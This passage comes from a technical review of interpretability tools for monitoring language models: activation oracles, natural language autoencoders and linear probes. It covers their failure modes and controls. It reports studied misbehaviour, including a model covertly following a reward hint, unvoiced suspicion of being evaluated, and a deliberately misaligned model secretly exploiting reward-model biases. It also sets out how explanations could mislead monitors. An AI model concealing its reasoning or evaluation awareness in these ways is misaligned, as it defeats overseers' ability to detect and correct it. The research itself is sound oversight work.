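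But the oracle was still wrong 79% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues never trained it to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it has little information. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes the same tendency to give vague or invented answers and recommends training oracles to express uncertainty.

A wider span of activations helps here, as it did for some of the sabotage probes. The post *Building better activation oracles* reports that the best single layer for an oracle to read was 62% of the way through the model, and that the oracle worked better still with five neighbouring layers.

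### Natural Language Autoencoders

An oracle can guess an answer from the question alone, such as "yes" when asked whether a user is Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) avoids this by asking no specific question. Its method pairs two language models that both start as copies of the target. The verbaliser reads one activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and tries to reproduce $h$. The score is the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, which is 1 minus the unexplained variance used for the encoding probes. Always predicting the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

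Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the score is 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that the reconstructor can turn back into the original activation, while the reconstructor keeps learning from those explanations. This raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Without the first stage, some runs ended in garbled text even as the score improved.

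### Reading the prompt back

Activations retain much of the prompt, so a language-model monitor could recover the prompt and base its answer on that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion. The monitor can also fill gaps from its own knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a standard test for language models that read another model's activations. The test asks questions such as which currency a country uses, where the target model's prompt names the country. A reader given the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an average accuracy of 0.64. An ordinary copy of Llama had the same average when given the prompts as text, and again when given only reconstructions of the prompts, which a separately trained model had produced from the activations. This test therefore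 can't show whether a reader has learned anything about the target model beyond its input.

For a stricter test, they invented people with made-up nationalities and favourite foods, and trained a reader, but not the target, on their biographies. They argue that a faithful reader should then score 0, since the target has no information about these people. The reader scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Zero is too strict a standard for a reader that always answers, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a random guess would be right at least a tenth of the time. But the method scored no higher when the target was trained on the biographies too. It then reached 0.24, compared with an average of 0.27 when only the reader was trained on them.

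Autoencoders invent details as well. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often correct than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They also acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't encode.

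### Evidence from edited explanations and hidden suspicions

Some of Anthropic's best evidence comes from editing explanations. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that token. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

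The later layers therefore respond to the direction the edit produced. As with other steering experiments, this is weaker evidence that the original activation contained everything in the explanation. The behaviour was also brittle and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used explanations to look for cases where the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the explanation for any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of internal coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion.

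False alarms accumulate over the 50 explanations, so an independent error in one explanation out of a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend focusing on those differences.

They can't observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have:

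- Evaluation transcripts generally triggered more flags than real use did.
- Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the rate, and steering away lowered it.
- Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations tried, though several of the differences were within noise.

These checks make pure invention unlikely, but they don't establish whether the model or the verbaliser recognised the test. A realistic rewrite removes cues from the text, so it would lower the rate even if the activations held only those cues and the verbaliser inferred the test from them. The steering vector came from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so a good verbaliser should report that content whether or not the unsteered model had recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbaliser has less room for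 inference than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but a late activation can summarise much of the conversation.

A similar question applies to their audit of a deliberately misaligned model. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned from fabricated documents that reward models share certain biases, and then learned to exploit those biases secretly. An auditing agent with an autoencoder could identify this cause of the misalignment without access to the training data. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the fabricated documents' content. The activations seem to have mattered as well, since the outputs of autoencoders trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models.

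### What a reconstruction score leaves open

The two-bit example shows why we can't tell from the reconstructor's score whether the verbaliser read a conclusion in the target's activations or drew it itself. Suppose the target stores only $a$ (whether a document says a file exists) and $b$ (whether the reply says it exists), with $a=1$ and $b=0$. One explanation lists the two facts. Another describes a reply that contradicts the document by denying that the file exists. The reconstructor can recover both bits from either explanation, so both get a perfect score, even though the target never computed the contradiction.

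Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general result. Let $V$ be the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor, and $\sigma$ any reversible relabelling of texts, such as swapping "test" and "real user" wherever they occur. If the verbaliser applies $\sigma$ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V.$$

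The reconstruction scores stay the same, but a person reading the explanations now believes that tests are real and real users are tests. So even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true when read in plain English.

The theorem doesn't show that trained autoencoders develop such codes, and the evidence suggests that codes are a minor problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. False content seems to be the greater risk. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder that started from implausible explanations reached a score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard one. A judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, and 7.6% of the standard one's. (*How robust are natural language autoencoders* cautions that an implausible claim could still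 be a true account of the computation.)

### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï therefore judged explanations by whether they help a monitor choose a true account over false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as its topic or the user's request. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A monitor reads some evidence and ranks the accounts. Its score is the share of false versions it ranks below the true one.

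The wording of a lineup can give the answer away, for example if the rivals all resemble one another. To measure this, Denamganaï runs each monitor again with evidence from a different conversation. The result is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right evidence covers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

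These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account so that a monitor can't succeed by matching the original wording.

| Monitor | Score | Floor | Gain | Gain with paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model judge reading the transcript | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge reading the explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
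| Linear probe reading the activation | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

On Gemma-3-12B, the judge gained about 25% from explanations. An Activation Oracle given the generic request "Describe this text." produced a gain of 19%, but it was reading a layer it had not been trained on.

The transcript had to be the best possible evidence here. If a transcript $T$ settles whether an account is true, written $Y$, then the data-processing inequality gives

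$$I(Y;Z) \leq I(Y;h) \leq I(Y;T) = H(Y),$$

where $h$ is the activation and $Z$ the explanation. Explanations could have come close to this ceiling but didn't. They preserve the gist, since the same judge scored 0.857 when the rivals were accounts of other conversations, but most of the details that distinguish a true account from a close rival are missing.

The experiment puts explanations at a disadvantage in one respect, because the judge saw only one explanation of one activation near the end of each conversation, whereas Anthropic's researchers compare explanations across many tokens. The linear probe's gain with paraphrased accounts was small and not distinguishable from zero, which suggests that much of the detail may be hard to recover from that activation by any method. The selection of rivals also explains part of the transcript's near-perfect score, since Denamganaï kept only those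 that another judge had rejected after reading the transcript.

### A hint that the explanations leave out

Explanations would be most valuable for facts that readers can't determine from the transcript. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. As in the hint test of the FIBS probes, the ground truth comes from asking the same question without the hint. In the positive cases, a hint such as a professor's opinion pointed to an option other than the model's original answer, and the model switched to it. In the controls, the hint pointed to the option the model had already chosen without it. In both cases, the prompt contains a hint naming a letter, and the model answers with that letter and no written reasoning.

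A monitor that can answer the questions could use a shortcut. The hints that caused a switch always pointed to wrong options, while the control hints often pointed to right ones. Calling a hint decisive whenever it was wrong would give an AUROC of 0.82 on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. Shuffling the evidence doesn't expose this shortcut, because it removes the question too. Denamganaï therefore also reports results for questions the model got wrong without a hint, where every hint points to a wrong option.

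A linear probe on the activation had an AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. On questions without the shortcut, the Qwen probe reached 0.84, though with few examples (95% interval 0.67 to 0.96). None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. No monitor that read the explanations gained more than 8%, and replacing them with an Activation Oracle's answers didn't help.

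A probe with about 3,600 weights recovered information that a verbaliser with billions barely conveyed. The probe had labelled examples of the exact distinction, and Denamganaï chose the token position where it worked best. Nothing required the verbaliser's explanation to mention the hint. Capacity doesn't explain the difference, since a language model can compute any linear function that the probe can.

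The maze experiments of Dimofte and colleagues separate these two factors by comparing trained linear probes with the J-Lens, a fixed linear map from an activation to the words the model is poised to write. On GPT-OSS-20B, the J-Lens predicted the next move with a balanced accuracy of 0.266, barely better than guessing, while the trained probe reached 0.800 at the same layer. Both detectors are linear, so the difference comes from training on labels.

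A fairer comparison on hints would involve fine-tuning the oracle or the verbaliser on the probe's labels. Until someone runs it, if an explanation doesn't mention a hint or a lie, an operator shouldn't take that as evidence that the activation contains no trace of one.

### Controls for a reader of this size

Even when a reader recovers a real secret from a model's activations, asking the model might have worked as well, so the reader can seem more useful than it is. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some had learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict others.

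When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool for reading their internals. When the explanations were missing or misleading, methods based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. If $D$ is the set of observed decisions, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output and $Y$ the decision on a new input $X$, then the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

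$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

A tool adds nothing if it only reveals what we could learn by prompting the model. *Pando* didn't test Activation Oracles, but Karvonen and colleagues compared theirs with methods that only prompt the model. The oracles did at least as well as the best of these methods on two of the three kinds of secret, and worse on the third.

Direct questioning is therefore one baseline for a language-model reader. Three more controls help to locate the source of its answers.

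| Control | What the reader receives | What a high score would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled activations | The same question, with activations from another conversation | The question or the answer options give the result away |
| Text only | The transcript, with no activations | Reading comprehension is enough |
| Untrained target | Activations from a model that never learned the property, run on the same text | The reader draws on the text or its own knowledge |

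Beating the shuffling control alone proves little, because shuffling removes all of the activations' information about the prompt as well as anything specific to the model. The text-only reader should match the activation reader in size and training.

The most informative control for a model-level property is to run the reader on the target model as it was before being trained to have that property. Suppose a reader reports an assumption that the user is female in 80% of conversations with a model trained to assume this, and in 75% of the same conversations with the original model. Nearly all of its reports would then come from something other than the trained assumption. In Anthropic's audit, the researchers could apply the same autoencoder to activations from the unmodified Haiku 3.5. If the autoencoder still mentioned biased reward models, the mentions would have come from its own weights.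 The researchers could also initialize the autoencoder from the unmodified model, which never saw the fabricated documents. They report informally that autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, so this autoencoder might still work on the misaligned version.

As with probes, though, a reader might detect only that one target has had extra training. The 20 models with secret words allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher could give them all the same prompt and swap their activations. The text, question and kind of training would then be the same, so only a reader that gets the word from the activations would change its answer to match each model.
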